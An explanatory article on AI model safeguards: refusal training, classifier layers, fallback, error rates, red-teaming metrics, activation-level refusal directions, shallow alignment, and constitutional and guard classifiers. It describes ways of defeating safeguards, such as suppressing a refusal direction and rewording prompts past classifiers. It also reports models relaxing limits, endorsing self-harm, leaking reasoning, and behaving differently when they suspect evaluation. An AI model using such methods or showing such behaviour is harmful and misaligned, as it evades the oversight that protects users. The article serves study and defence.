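# How refusal and misuse detection depend on an AI model and its classifiers, and how red-teaming tests them

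## What stands between a harmful request and an answer

Safeguards are the measures a company uses to try to stop people from causing harm with its AI model. These are mostly large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, which write text and code and increasingly carry out long tasks with software tools. Training makes such a model tend to refuse certain requests. Developers then add other protections: rules about who may use which model, separate programs called classifiers that score a conversation for signs of misuse and intervene when the score exceeds a set threshold, and a later review of stored conversations.

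A user who gets no answer often cannot tell whether the model or a classifier was responsible, so it helps to distinguish refusals from blocks. A *refusal* is the model's own decision, learned in training, to decline a request or answer only the safe part of it. A *block* occurs when a classifier outside the model stops the exchange. Refusals and blocks go wrong for different reasons and need different fixes. Companies do not always separate the terms. Anthropic, for example, also uses "refusal" for a classifier's stop in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers.

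### One model under two names

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released one new model as two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Both have the same weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the test report that accompanied the release. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the general public with added classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model, and some work on building frontier AI systems. It released Mythos 5 with fewer safeguards to a small group of vetted organisations that defend widely used software, under a programme called Project Glasswing.

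When Fable 5's classifiers fire, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, takes over, which greatly limits what a customer can get done. In a test built on the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine, Mythos 5 with its safeguards off produced a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw) in 221 of 250 trials, or 88.4%, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8. Anthropic published no separate cyber scores for Fable 5 because, it said, the classifiers fired so consistently in these tests that Fable 5 performed almost identically to Opus 4.8.

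On a broader set of harmful requests, the two products barely differ. Anthropic's testers sent prompts from 16 policy areas in seven languages and counted how often the response gave no help with the harm. Mythos 5, without deployment safeguards, scored 97.09%, and Fable 5, with its classifiers running, scored 96.94%, a gap within the margin of error. This result would be expected if the refusals come from the shared weights and the added classifiers cover only a few subjects.

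The model names alone do not show which safeguards are off. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, written for developers, describes Mythos 5 as having no safety classifiers. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), says they are lifted only "in some areas". It also describes a planned third configuration for biologists, with the biology and chemistry classifiers off and the cyber classifiers on, but calls it Fable 5 in one passage and Mythos 5 in another. Safeguards can also change under the same name, as when Anthropic updated Fable 5's biology classifier on August 6. To know what a service will refuse, a reader therefore needs the configuration, the customer's permissions and the date as well as the model's name.

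### The path of a request

Suppose that a user uploads the source code of a program and asks for a working exploit for a flaw in it.

The service checks the account before anything reads the request. Using only information about the person or organisation, it can offer a model, withhold it, or lift particular classifiers. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), which covers an earlier generation of models, says that staff manually review customers who want an exemption. They check whether the organisation is legitimate, whether it complies with company policy and how well it protects its information. Ordinary users see only that Mythos 5 is missing from the list of models. OpenAI similarly gives only vetted researchers and partners unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

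The input classifier comes next. It checks everything the model reads, including files, web search results and stored memory, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, so the uploaded code could trigger a block by itself. The classifier can pass the request, stop it, or send it to a check that uses more compute. Fable 5's cyber safeguards use the last option. A probe, which is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text), screens all traffic and sends whatever looks suspicious to a separate language model for a combined verdict. This kind of probe can only work while the main model is running, so the stages overlap in practice.

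When a classifier blocks a request in the Claude apps, an Opus model answers instead, which is called fallback. The user sees a notice and a label naming the Opus model, and the conversation stays on that model unless the user switches back. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses. Programmers who call the model from their own software get no substitute answer unless they have set one up; they receive a technically successful response with the stop reason "refusal". Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, point out that the model's own refusals carry the same stop reason. Another field names the classifier responsible, but it can be empty, and then even the programmer may be unable to tell whether the model refused or a classifier blocked the request.

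If the request for an exploit gets through, the model may still decline it. The model can respond in many more ways than a classifier can, and the user sees its response as ordinary prose. It can explain the flaw without writing the exploit, give reasons, or take the earlier conversation into account. In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user gathered the components of a covert influence campaign over several turns, and Mythos 5 declined the later requests because of what the earlier ones already amounted to. Standing instructions from the operator, known as a system prompt, also affect the model's decisions. With the prompt for Anthropic's own chat service, Fable 5's harmless-response rate rose from 96.94% to 98.51%, while its refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.01% to 0.49%.

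An output classifier checks the response as the model produces it. Some requests look innocent until the model begins to answer, and this is the first chance to check the answer itself. But the classifier may stop the response late. When a reply appears word by word, the user may already have read half of it. In the launch arrangement Bricken and colleagues describe, that text stays on the screen and Opus 4.8 continues from there. The delay is greater in long tasks. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in a browser engine, Fable 5's cyber safeguards flagged 407 of 410 runs, on average after 27 turns.

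Reviewing logs afterwards cannot stop an answer the user already has, but it can reveal patterns across many requests. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* gives espionage and data-extortion campaigns as examples of misuse that only shows when many exchanges are analysed together, so the company keeps prompts and outputs for 30 days. Monitoring programs can also be slower and more powerful than real-time classifiers, because no user is waiting for them. Anthropic said in 2025 that when monitoring finds a working attack, engineers can often adjust the classifiers within one to ten days. Ordinary users don't notice the monitoring, and by default no employee can read their stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers can get access only through a controlled route, for instance after an automatic flag.

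Some businesses cannot accept even this much storage. According to its *Covered Models* page, Anthropic offers eligible customers a temporary option without retention until a system is available that can keep the monitoring data on infrastructure the customer controls. Real-time classifiers still apply to those customers, but a pattern spread over weeks of requests is harder to find if the requests have not been kept.

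### Getting past the model and getting past the system

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak of the model alone gets it to comply with a request that its training should have led it to decline. A jailbreak of the whole system also gets the harmful content past every classifier to the user.

When a model runs without classifiers, an attacker who persuades it to comply gets an answer. On Fable 5, an attacker may persuade the model and still be blocked by a classifier, or may get a request past the input classifier and have the model refuse it. A report that someone has "jailbroken" a model is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which layers were running and what output the attacker received. Similarly, a block on a dangerous prompt is no evidence that the model itself would have refused it.

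Jailbreaks also differ in how much they unlock. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) distinguishes minor jailbreaks, which unlock behaviour that is very unlikely to be harmful, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one specific dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of dangerous behaviour. Definitions of universal jailbreaks vary, so a count of them depends on which definition the tester used. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it meant a technique that lets someone use the model as if it had no safeguards. In its 2025 report, a "highly effective" universal jailbreak had to yield detailed and accurate information on most questions within a domain.

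### Counting the errors

Classifiers miss some harmful requests and block some harmless ones. A service might, for example, receive 100 harmful and 9,900 harmless requests on a sensitive subject. Its classifier scores each request and blocks those that score above a *threshold*. The table compares two thresholds.

| Threshold | Harmful, blocked | Harmful, passed | Harmless, blocked | Harmless, passed |
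|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 90 | 10 | 99 | 9,801 |
| Low | 98 | 2 | 495 | 9,405 |

A harmful request that passes is a *false negative*, and a harmless request that is blocked is a *false positive*. With the high threshold, the false negative rate is 10% (10 of 100 harmful requests) and the false positive rate is 1% (99 of 9,900 harmless requests). Lowering the threshold cuts the false negative rate to 2% but raises the false positive rate to 5%, so the service blocks eight more harmful requests and 396 more harmless ones. Under both settings, most blocked requests are harmless because there are so many more harmless requests than harmful ones.

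Anthropic deliberately leaned towards the low setting for Fable 5. It calls the band of probably harmless requests that it chooses to block a *safety margin*, and it made this margin much larger than in any earlier launch. The company reported that the safeguards came into play in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure counts sessions instead of requests and includes correct blocks, so it is not a false positive rate.

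Anthropic's test method may explain why this figure seems at odds with the 0.01% of harmless prompts that Fable 5 declined in the company's tests. The prompts came from 16 general policy areas, and the fallback mechanism was on, so a prompt that a classifier blocked and Opus 4.8 then answered may well have counted as answered. Neither figure measures how often a classifier will block a security engineer's legitimate work. Anthropic advises people who use Fable 5 for routine security tasks to "expect high fallback rates".

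The rates in the table describe requests as they happen to arrive. *Red-teaming* tests safeguards by having people or programs attack them with permission. The result is usually reported as an *attack success rate*, the share of attempts, or of target requests, on which the attack obtains the harmful content. Suppose testers take the 100 harmful requests above, rework each one until it succeeds or they give up, and get answers to 30 of them after 3,000 attempts. The attack success rate is then 30% of targets or 1% of attempts. Both are correct, so a rate reported without its denominator is of little use. The 30% is also compatible with a false negative rate of 2% on requests as they arrive, because attackers search for requests that the safeguards miss.

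In internal tests, Anthropic used an automated attacker it had built, with up to 400 turns per run. The attacker got Opus 4.8, under its default safeguards, to complete 57% of a set of short cyber tasks, and got Fable 5 to complete 5%.

### Requests with two uses

Some requests are *dual-use*, meaning that they serve a legitimate purpose for one person and a dangerous one for another, so the table's division of requests into harmful and harmless often fails. Dual-use requests are common in cybersecurity. A defender has to find a flaw before repairing it, and demonstrating that the flaw is exploitable helps the defender decide how urgent the repair is. An attacker also needs to find the flaw and show that it can be exploited.

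Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic tested Mythos 5 on a step in designing adeno-associated viruses, which carry gene therapies into cells. The task was to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, and models of this class did better than sophisticated systems built specially for proteins. The result is promising for medicine, but Anthropic warned that the same ability could help someone design a dangerous virus.

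In cybersecurity, Anthropic sorts requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful ones, and blocks the last two. Searching for vulnerabilities counts as ambiguous, and building a chain of exploits counts as harmful. Where to draw these lines is a policy decision, and it affects the measured error rates. People who consider vulnerability research legitimate will count each block on it as a false positive, while those who consider it an attack will count the block as a success. These classifications can have serious consequences. A report that Fable 5 had identified software vulnerabilities, which Anthropic judged to be routine defensive work, preceded the US export controls that led the company to suspend Fable 5 and another model in June 2026.

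Anthropic set much broader restrictions in biology, and at launch most requests related to biology or chemistry fell back to Opus 4.8. The company said it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with high-risk research. It also said models had become better at real scientific tasks, so its older, narrower block on bioweapons questions might no longer be enough. The broader restrictions hinder legitimate researchers, and months later Anthropic still advised against using Fable 5 for professional biology or drug development. It listed virology, toxicology and drug design among the subjects likely to trigger a fallback.

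A better classifier would remove some of these errors, but probably not all of them, because two people with opposite intentions can send the same words. Telling them apart requires information about who they are, and only the account check has much of that. This is the argument for vetted access, which lets a hospital laboratory or a security firm use the model without the relevant blocks. But Anthropic's 2025 report lists abuse of these exemptions among the ways an attacker might get sustained help from a model, and the company pays outside firms to watch for markets in access keys stolen from exempt organisations.

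## How a model learns to refuse, and where that learning is thin

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, across a very large amount of text. It can then continue almost any kind of writing, but it has no settled habit of declining requests. Developers add that habit in a later stage called post-training, about which they publish few details. Anthropic says it steers post-training towards the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and that it uses crowd workers to choose between responses and to attack its models. The main techniques are well known, though, and they reward different things.

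### Examples, comparisons and written policies

The simplest technique trains the model on example replies, including refusals, that people write or an existing model generates. Training adjusts the model's weights to make each token of the example more probable, given the request and the tokens before it. The model learns to reproduce the refusals but not necessarily the reasons for them, so it may rely on a superficial cue. If most training requests that contain the word "kill" are answered with a refusal, the model may also refuse to explain how to kill a frozen computer program. Developers try to prevent this by including harmless requests that look alarming, together with helpful answers.

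Preference training uses comparisons. The model produces two replies to the same request, and a person or another model picks the better one. From many such choices, developers commonly train a separate reward model that gives every reply a score. If reply A scores a and reply B scores b, the probability that a rater prefers A is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)).

If A scores two points higher, raters should prefer it about 88% of the time. Further training then pushes the main model towards replies that score highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common shortcut, skips the reward model and trains the main model directly on the pairs. Both methods teach the model to produce what raters prefer. Raters want helpful answers and safe ones, and a single score covers both, so the model learns a trade-off between them.

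The model can go through all of this without ever reading the policy that the raters were applying. *Deliberative Alignment* (Guan et al., OpenAI, 2024) describes a way to teach the policy directly to reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. The researchers gave a model the relevant safety policy with each request and kept the replies that reasoned well from the policy to an answer. They then trained the model to produce the same reasoning and answer without the policy, so that it had to recall the rules. Finally, they used reinforcement learning, in which a judge model with access to the policy scored how well the answers complied. The judge did not see the chain of thought, because rewarding the reasoning directly could teach a model to write reasoning that merely looks good.

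OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) still credits reasoning with helping models follow the company's policies, but OpenAI changed what it trains for in 2025, when it adopted what it calls safe completions with GPT-5. This training judges the content of the reply instead of sorting requests into those to answer and those to refuse. A model can then answer a dual-use question in general terms and leave out the dangerous detail. OpenAI also trained Astra with an adjustable boundary, so that it can decline a broader range of dual-use requests from users the company has flagged as potentially high-risk. Astra can therefore use some information about the user in its decision, while earlier models had to judge mostly by the words of the conversation.

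### What refusal looks like inside a model

Researchers with access to a model's weights can look for the effect of this training in its activations. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi and colleagues (2024) compared chat models' activations on harmful and harmless instructions and isolated one direction that controlled refusal. A direction is a fixed pattern across the activations that can be stronger or weaker. The models normally refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests from a public test set. When the researchers suppressed the direction, the models largely stopped refusing. When the researchers added it, the models refused harmless instructions.

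Refusal in these models could thus be adjusted while leaving most of what the model knew intact. A customer of Claude or ChatGPT cannot repeat the experiment, because it requires access to the weights. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has that access, so its developer cannot count on the refusals to survive.

Later work has disputed the claim that a single direction controls refusal. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes two of the challenges. Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions that could each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) distinguished the model's representation of a request as harmful from its tendency to refuse, and found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal while the representation of harm remained. If the same is true of the largest commercial models, a probe may be able to detect a danger that the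 reply doesn't reveal.

*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (2026) partly reconciles the two views. The researchers compared 11 kinds of refusal, some on safety grounds and others because the model lacked an ability or the request was too vague. The kinds had distinct directions, with the safety-related ones close together. Yet steering a model along any of them produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The researchers traced this to a core of internal features common to all the kinds, and found that additional features mostly shaped the style of the refusal.

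The claim that only one direction controls refusal has not held up, but the idea that refusal can be turned up or down has held up fairly well. Turning it up makes a model refuse more without making it better at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones, and adjusting a classifier's threshold has the same limitation. All this evidence comes from models whose internals researchers could examine. Outsiders cannot run the same experiments on Fable 5 or Astra.

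### The first few words of a reply

Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had changed mainly the first few tokens of a reply in the models they studied. They used Gemma and Llama 2, open models from Google and Meta, because they considered the safety training of these models the closest available to that of the leading proprietary ones.

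This result arises partly because a model chooses each token based on the ones before it. Once a reply has begun "I can't help with", the most natural continuation is a refusal, and the model needs almost no safety training to write the rest. Safety training can therefore produce nearly all the behavior shown in its examples by changing just the opening. But if a harmful reply gets past its opening without a refusal, little in the training teaches the model to stop. Qi and colleagues connected this weakness to several types of attack. They proposed training methods to extend the effect of safety training further into the reply and to protect the opening tokens during later fine-tuning.

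*Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) suggests that a model keeps track of harm as it writes. The researchers read the internal state of models at different points in a reply and found only a weak signal of harm at the reply's ordinary words. When they inserted the marker that normally opens the assistant's turn, the state at that marker clearly separated harmful replies from harmless ones, and the separation grew as the reply went on. Like the work of Zhao and colleagues, this suggests that a model may have the information it needs to stop and still not use it.

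Better training can also suppress unsafe text further into a reply. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with a method that introduces the training material in stages. For 200 unsafe replies, the researchers measured how strongly each method suppressed every token up to position 128. Across three models, total suppression was about three times as large with the staged method. Between positions 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, average suppression was 9.0 with the staged method and 3.3 with standard DPO. The staged method also made the models more resistant to attacks that bypass the opening of a reply. However, the 200 replies resembled the training data, so it is unclear how far into a reply the effect extends on unfamiliar requests.

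In September 2026 Anthropic reported a similar-looking pattern in Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, which sometimes refused a request about illegal drugs and then gave related practical detail. In one test it declined to name an injection dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Shallow training could produce this, but so could a deliberate preference for reducing harm to someone who will take the drug anyway. Anthropic did not test which explanation was correct. It noted that its grading was deliberately strict and that many of the replies it marked down had actively discouraged drug use.

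### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

In *Jailbroken* (2023), Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt gave two reasons why attacks on a model's refusals succeed.

*Competing objectives* arise because a model is trained to follow instructions, be useful and stay within safety rules, and a request can make these goals conflict. Suppose a school sets up a maths tutor with the instruction never to give away an answer. A pupil writes, "I got 42. Is that right?" A helpful tutor would reply, but a plain yes would reveal the answer. The model has learned both to be helpful and to follow instructions, and its training may not have settled which takes priority here.

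*Mismatched generalisation* means that a model's abilities extend further than its safety training. Suppose developers use only English examples to teach a model to add "check with your pharmacist" whenever it answers a question about cold remedies. Someone then asks in Welsh, and the model gives a good answer without the advice. It learned Welsh from the huge range of text in its initial training, but learned to add the advice from a much smaller set of examples. The habit may not carry over to every form of request the model can understand.

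Clearer priorities may resolve a conflict between the model's goals, but a gap in what its safety training covers needs broader training, or training that teaches a principle the model can apply to new cases. Making the model larger may not help with the gap, since a more capable model understands more kinds of input that its safety training has to cover.

Reasoning should help with both. A model that works through a request before answering has a chance to notice the conflict, or to restate an unfamiliar request in familiar terms. In its report on tests that it and Anthropic ran on each other's models in 2025, OpenAI linked reasoning to GPT-5's better resistance to misuse. But new models differ from old ones in many ways. Astra, for example, also had new training aimed at jailbreaks, so we can't attribute its improvement to reasoning alone.

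These problems remain in Anthropic's recent models. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers, yet the company's reviewers found it somewhat more susceptible than Mythos 5 to framings that made a harmful request seem legitimate, such as a historical exercise. The model also sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in the conversation. A reasoning model can also recognise a risk without acting on it. In one child-safety test, Mythos 5 recognised that the information a user wanted could be misused, but it only added warnings and left the substance of its answer unchanged.

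A model's reasoning can also leak sensitive material. In a small number of Anthropic's tests, the visible summary of Mythos 5's reasoning contained sensitive material that the final answer correctly withheld. Anthropic advises developers to limit who can see these summaries.

### How well models refuse plain requests

Anthropic's June 2026 results show how a model behaves when nobody uses a jailbreak. The single-turn tests check the reply to one request. In the multi-turn tests, a Claude model plays a user with a persona, goals and tactics specified by policy experts, and the tested model passes only if the whole conversation is appropriate. The table gives the overall single-turn results, and both single-turn and multi-turn scores for two subject areas.

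| Test | Mythos 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, no system prompt | Fable 5, Claude app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests, all areas: harmless replies | 97.09% | 96.94% | 98.51% |
| Harmless requests, all areas: declined | 0.03% | 0.01% | 0.49% |
| Child safety, single-turn: harmless replies | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Child safety, multi-turn: appropriate throughout | 89% | 88% | 96% |
| Suicide and self-harm, single-turn: harmless replies | 99.67% | 99.34% | 99.95% |
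| Suicide and self-harm, multi-turn: appropriate throughout | 54% | 58% | 96% |

Without a system prompt, Opus 4.8 refused only 0.35% of harmless requests and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40%, though both rates were many times that of Mythos 5. The two older models did slightly better than Mythos 5 on harmful requests, at 97.46% and 97.71%, so the more capable model was not the safer one on this test.

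The multi-turn scores are much lower, especially on suicide and self-harm, where Mythos 5 failed 46% of conversations. A conversation could fail without the model helping anyone to hurt themselves. Reviewers' complaints included suggestions of substitute behaviours that clinicians dispute and diagnostic labels, such as depression, that the user had not mentioned. One poor turn can fail an entire conversation, and the margin of error is 14 percentage points. Even so, these problems were hard to predict from the single-turn score of 99.67%.

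With the app's system prompt, Fable 5's score on the same test rose from 58% to 96%. So instructions can make up for a good deal that training left out, at least in Anthropic's own app. A business that builds on the model has to write comparable instructions itself. The prompt did less to stop the model from sometimes endorsing self-harm as an effective way of coping, so Anthropic is considering changes to future training.

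Fable 5.1 shows a similar divide. Without a system prompt, its harmless-reply rate fell to 94.67% and it declined 0% of harmless requests. In the app, those figures were 99.53% and 0.34%. Its multi-turn results were broadly comparable to those of Mythos 5, though worse on surveillance, biological weapons and violent extremism. Small differences between reports should be read with caution, because Anthropic attributes such changes to routine updates of its tests. For example, the September report gives Fable 5 a score of 99.54% in the app, about a point higher than in June.

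In its September card for Astra, OpenAI used a harder set of prompts, taken from real conversations that its existing models had not handled ideally. OpenAI tested the model without the surrounding safeguards and reported that it matched or beat GPT-5.6 Sol across the safety tests. It also found Astra less likely to refuse harmless requests or to add judgmental caveats. These scores are not comparable with Anthropic's, because the companies use different prompts, policies and graders.

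Safety scores can depend more on the prompts than on the model. On difficult prompts about harassment, the models OpenAI compared when it released GPT-5.5 scored between 0.706 and 0.822. On a sample meant to represent ordinary traffic, OpenAI estimated that 99.9534% of GPT-5.4 Thinking's outputs would comply with its harassment policy, or about one violation in 2,100. The estimate for ordinary traffic indicates how often users will see a bad reply, while the difficult prompts show developers what to fix. Graders can also be wrong. GPT-5.5's score on hate fell to 0.868, and OpenAI traced the drop to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies allow.

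Refusal tests should also score how a model handles harmless requests, since a model that refused everything would otherwise get full marks for safety. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced a third-party index that combines the two scores and gives more weight to refusals of harmful requests. The index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns, which avoids most arguments about dual-use requests. The company tests proprietary models through the developers' own services, but runs open-weight models locally without safety classifiers. A proprietary model's score may therefore include blocks by safety classifiers as well as the model's own refusals, so comparing it with an open-weight model's score partly compares a whole system with a model alone.

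### Why a good score says little about an attack

Plain-request tests measure an average over prompts the tester chose, but an attacker can keep trying. If a model has a 99% chance of resisting each attempt, and the attempts are independent, its chance of resisting 100 attempts is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Real attempts are not independent, and a persistent attacker learns from each reply, so the true figure may well be lower. Attackers also deliberately look for conflicts between goals and for forms of request that safety training missed, whereas plain prompts mostly resemble the ones in that training.

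Fixed collections of attacks have a related weakness, because their prompts cannot change in response to the model's replies. OpenAI tested Astra on prompts that automated attackers had written to defeat its earlier models. As OpenAI expected, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol did worse than Astra, because the attackers had developed their prompts against models of that kind. To check that Astra could resist attackers other than those used in its training, OpenAI sensibly took half the prompts from an attacker it had kept out of training, but those prompts were fixed too.

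Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reported that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, released in November, more often expressed suspicion of being evaluated than any other recent Claude model did. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real settings harder to predict.

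OpenAI's multi-turn jailbreak test is closer to a real attack because its automated attackers change their approach based on the model's answers. The model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of an attacker's n attempts, so the test gets harder as n grows. Astra did better than earlier models against attackers quite different from those in its training. This is some evidence that its resistance carries over to new attacks, although OpenAI did the measuring itself. OpenAI tested the model alone, and says that classifiers and other safeguards make the deployed service much harder to jailbreak.

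## How separate classifiers screen requests and responses

A classifier outside the model has a narrower job than the model because it only has to judge whether an exchange belongs to a forbidden category, not write a useful answer. Developers can also retrain it without changing the model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) describes how Anthropic makes such a classifier, but leaves out some details for security.

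### From a written list to a trained classifier

The work starts with a constitution, which here means a list, in ordinary language, of content to block and content to allow. It is separate from the document about Claude's values that guides the model's own training. Anthropic's summary of the research, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), lists recipes for mustard as allowed and recipes for mustard gas as forbidden.

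The list for chemical weapons forbids help with acquiring, producing or weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals. Its allowed side is far longer and includes the chemistry of baking, school laboratory work, and even counterfeiting money and insider trading. The last two are crimes, but the researchers wanted a classifier that recognises only chemical weapons, so the model's own refusals still have to deal with other harmful requests.

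When the researchers added training examples based on the allowed side, detection of attacks also improved by more than 40%. The likely reason is that they set the threshold according to how many harmless requests the classifier may block. If harmless requests get high scores, the threshold has to go up, and more harmful requests then score below it and get through.

Next, a language model without refusal training writes requests for every category on the list, along with harmful and harmless replies. Another model removes any accidental refusals. The developers then multiply the examples by translating them, paraphrasing them, changing the system prompt and recasting them in the style of known jailbreaks. These changes preserve each example's meaning, so its label still applies. This is a fairly direct response to mismatched generalisation, since nobody can foresee every form a request might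 take, but a model can produce a great many with little effort. The classifiers generally improved with more kinds of rewriting, more data and larger model sizes.

More training examples did not always help. The researchers also trained an early prototype on attacks that a language model had invented. They dropped this material from a later version because its supposedly harmless examples were too close to the forbidden categories and interfered with training.

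The researchers got the best results by building the classifier from a model that had finished its initial training on text but had not yet been trained to refuse. Refusal training seems to give a model a standard of harm that can conflict with the list. For instance, the model may flag any discussion of explosives as dangerous when the list covers only chemical weapons.

### Scoring a reply before it is finished

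The input classifier receives the conversation inside a fixed text that describes the task and ends just before the verdict. It then completes the text with "harmful" or "not harmful".

The output classifier has less information, because it must judge a reply that the model is still writing. At every token, an added layer turns the classifier's internal state into a score between 0 and 1, which estimates whether the complete reply will be harmful, given only the part written so far. Each training example has one label for the whole reply, and training penalizes the classifier at every token where its estimate differs from that label.

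There is a complication. Once the service has stopped a reply, it cannot take the stop back, so the highest score so far matters more than the latest one. Suppose the scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.3, and the threshold is 0.6. The service stops at the third token, and the low fourth score never comes into play. To reflect this, the researchers trained the classifier on a mixture of the two. If s₁ to sₜ are the scores up to token t, the prediction that training corrects is

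pₜ = (1 − ω) · sₜ + ω · max(s₁, …, sₜ).

The weight ω starts at 0, so that the classifier learns from every token, and rises to 1 by three-quarters of the way through training. Starting with the maximum alone could make training unstable, because the classifier would then learn only from the highest-scoring token.

Even when an output classifier correctly stops a reply, the user may already have read harmful text. Sharma and colleagues took about 10,000 replies to attacks and, where the output classifier had intervened, cut the text at the token where the score crossed the threshold. A language model then checked the text a user would have seen and found it harmful in 117 cases, or 1.17% of the attempts.

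This output classifier checks only the reply, so it may miss a harmful reply that makes no sense without the request. The researchers therefore trained the input classifier to block requests for such replies. Anthropic later moved to exchange classifiers, which evaluate the reply together with the conversation.

### What the automated tests found

Sharma and colleagues report on more than one version, and their best figures do not all describe the same system. The prototype that faced human attackers covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, which is too much for a commercial product. An improved version for the same subjects reduced the false positive rate to about 1.74%. The best-known figures come from another improved version, which covered only chemical weapons and used a smaller model for its classifiers.

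| Measure | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | With the improved chemical-weapons classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | 86% | 4.4% |
| Refusals on ordinary traffic | baseline | 0.38 percentage points higher |
| Compute needed to run the system | baseline | 23.7% higher |

Anthropic generated 10,000 jailbreak prompts for this test. Some used rewriting styles that were absent from the classifiers' training data, which makes the result more convincing than if all the attacks had been familiar. The 86% is not the success rate of a typical attack, because all the prompts sought answers to the same ten questions and the researchers had already discarded any that failed against a model without refusal training. The test therefore measured how many potentially effective prompts the safeguards would stop.

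The rise in refusals amounts to about 19 in the sample of 5,000 conversations, and Anthropic says it was not statistically significant. The classifiers had a larger effect on chemistry-related conversations. In a sample of 1,000, they blocked 3.4%, on top of the 3.6% that the model itself refused. On a set of graduate-level chemistry questions, the false positive rate was 26.05%, compared with 1.50% on an easier set. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while catching the same share of attacks, so part of the problem seems to be that small classifiers don't understand advanced chemistry well enough.

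In a separate comparison, the researchers replayed a sample of prompts from the human red-teaming exercise against several combinations of defenses. A model without refusal training produced harmful content for about 16% of the prompts, and refusal training reduced this only to about 14%. An input classifier reduced it to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%. This probably overstates the classifiers' advantage a little, because many attackers had reworded their questions until they looked harmless, which left the model little to refuse. The rewording also explains why even the unprotected model produced harmful content so rarely.

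Sharma and colleagues called the improved system viable for deployment. A year later, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), also at Anthropic, wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* that its extra refusals and computation had made it less viable. Their new system flagged 0.05% of production traffic and needed far less computation, partly because it used probes and a cascade.

### Guard models with fixed categories

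Developers who run an open-weight model can download a guard model, a language model fine-tuned to check conversations for unsafe content. Meta's Llama Guard, first released in 2023, is the best-known family. Llama Guard 4, from April 2025, has 12 billion parameters and accepts both text and images. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, the categories involved, according to NVIDIA's *meta / llama-guard-4-12b*. NVIDIA's *llama guard 4 12b* (2025) lists the categories, which are numbered up to S14 and include sexual content, false information about voting procedures and abuse of tools that run code.

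Such a guard works as soon as a developer installs it, but Meta has already decided what counts as unsafe. For example, it has no category for posts about cheating, which a gaming forum might want to catch. The guard is also limited by its training data. Dingeto and Leeney (2026) point out in *AgentRedBench* that Llama Guard and similar models were trained on chat rather than on the emails, tickets and documents that an AI agent reads through its tools.

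### Guards that read a policy

Developers can instead give the guard a written policy along with the conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced two open-weight models of this kind, which reason about the policy before they give a verdict. They come with no default policy, as *AprielGuard* (2025) notes, so a developer has to supply one. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* introduced ready-made policies for protecting teenagers. A developer can change a written policy by editing the document, whereas changing a fixed-category guard might require new training data.

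Some guards fall between the two types. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), researchers changed Llama Guard 4's prompt to replace its categories with the moderation policy of Bluesky, a social network. But *TRACE* (2026) lists the model as not supporting custom categories. Both descriptions are probably fair, because new categories can be added to the prompt, but Meta trained the model on its own categories. According to *AdaGuard* (2026), Qwen3Guard, from the Chinese company Alibaba, keeps its own categories even when it is given a policy.

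A guard that reads a policy may still apply it incorrectly. *SafePyramid* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,000 conversations, each paired with three policies of increasing difficulty. The first contained rules that a guard could check separately. The second added exceptions and conditions, so that one rule could cancel or tighten another. The third expressed rules of this kind through invented concepts, to prevent the guard from relying on prior knowledge about safety. An answer counted as correct only if it named exactly the rules the conversation broke.

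| Model and method | Separate rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
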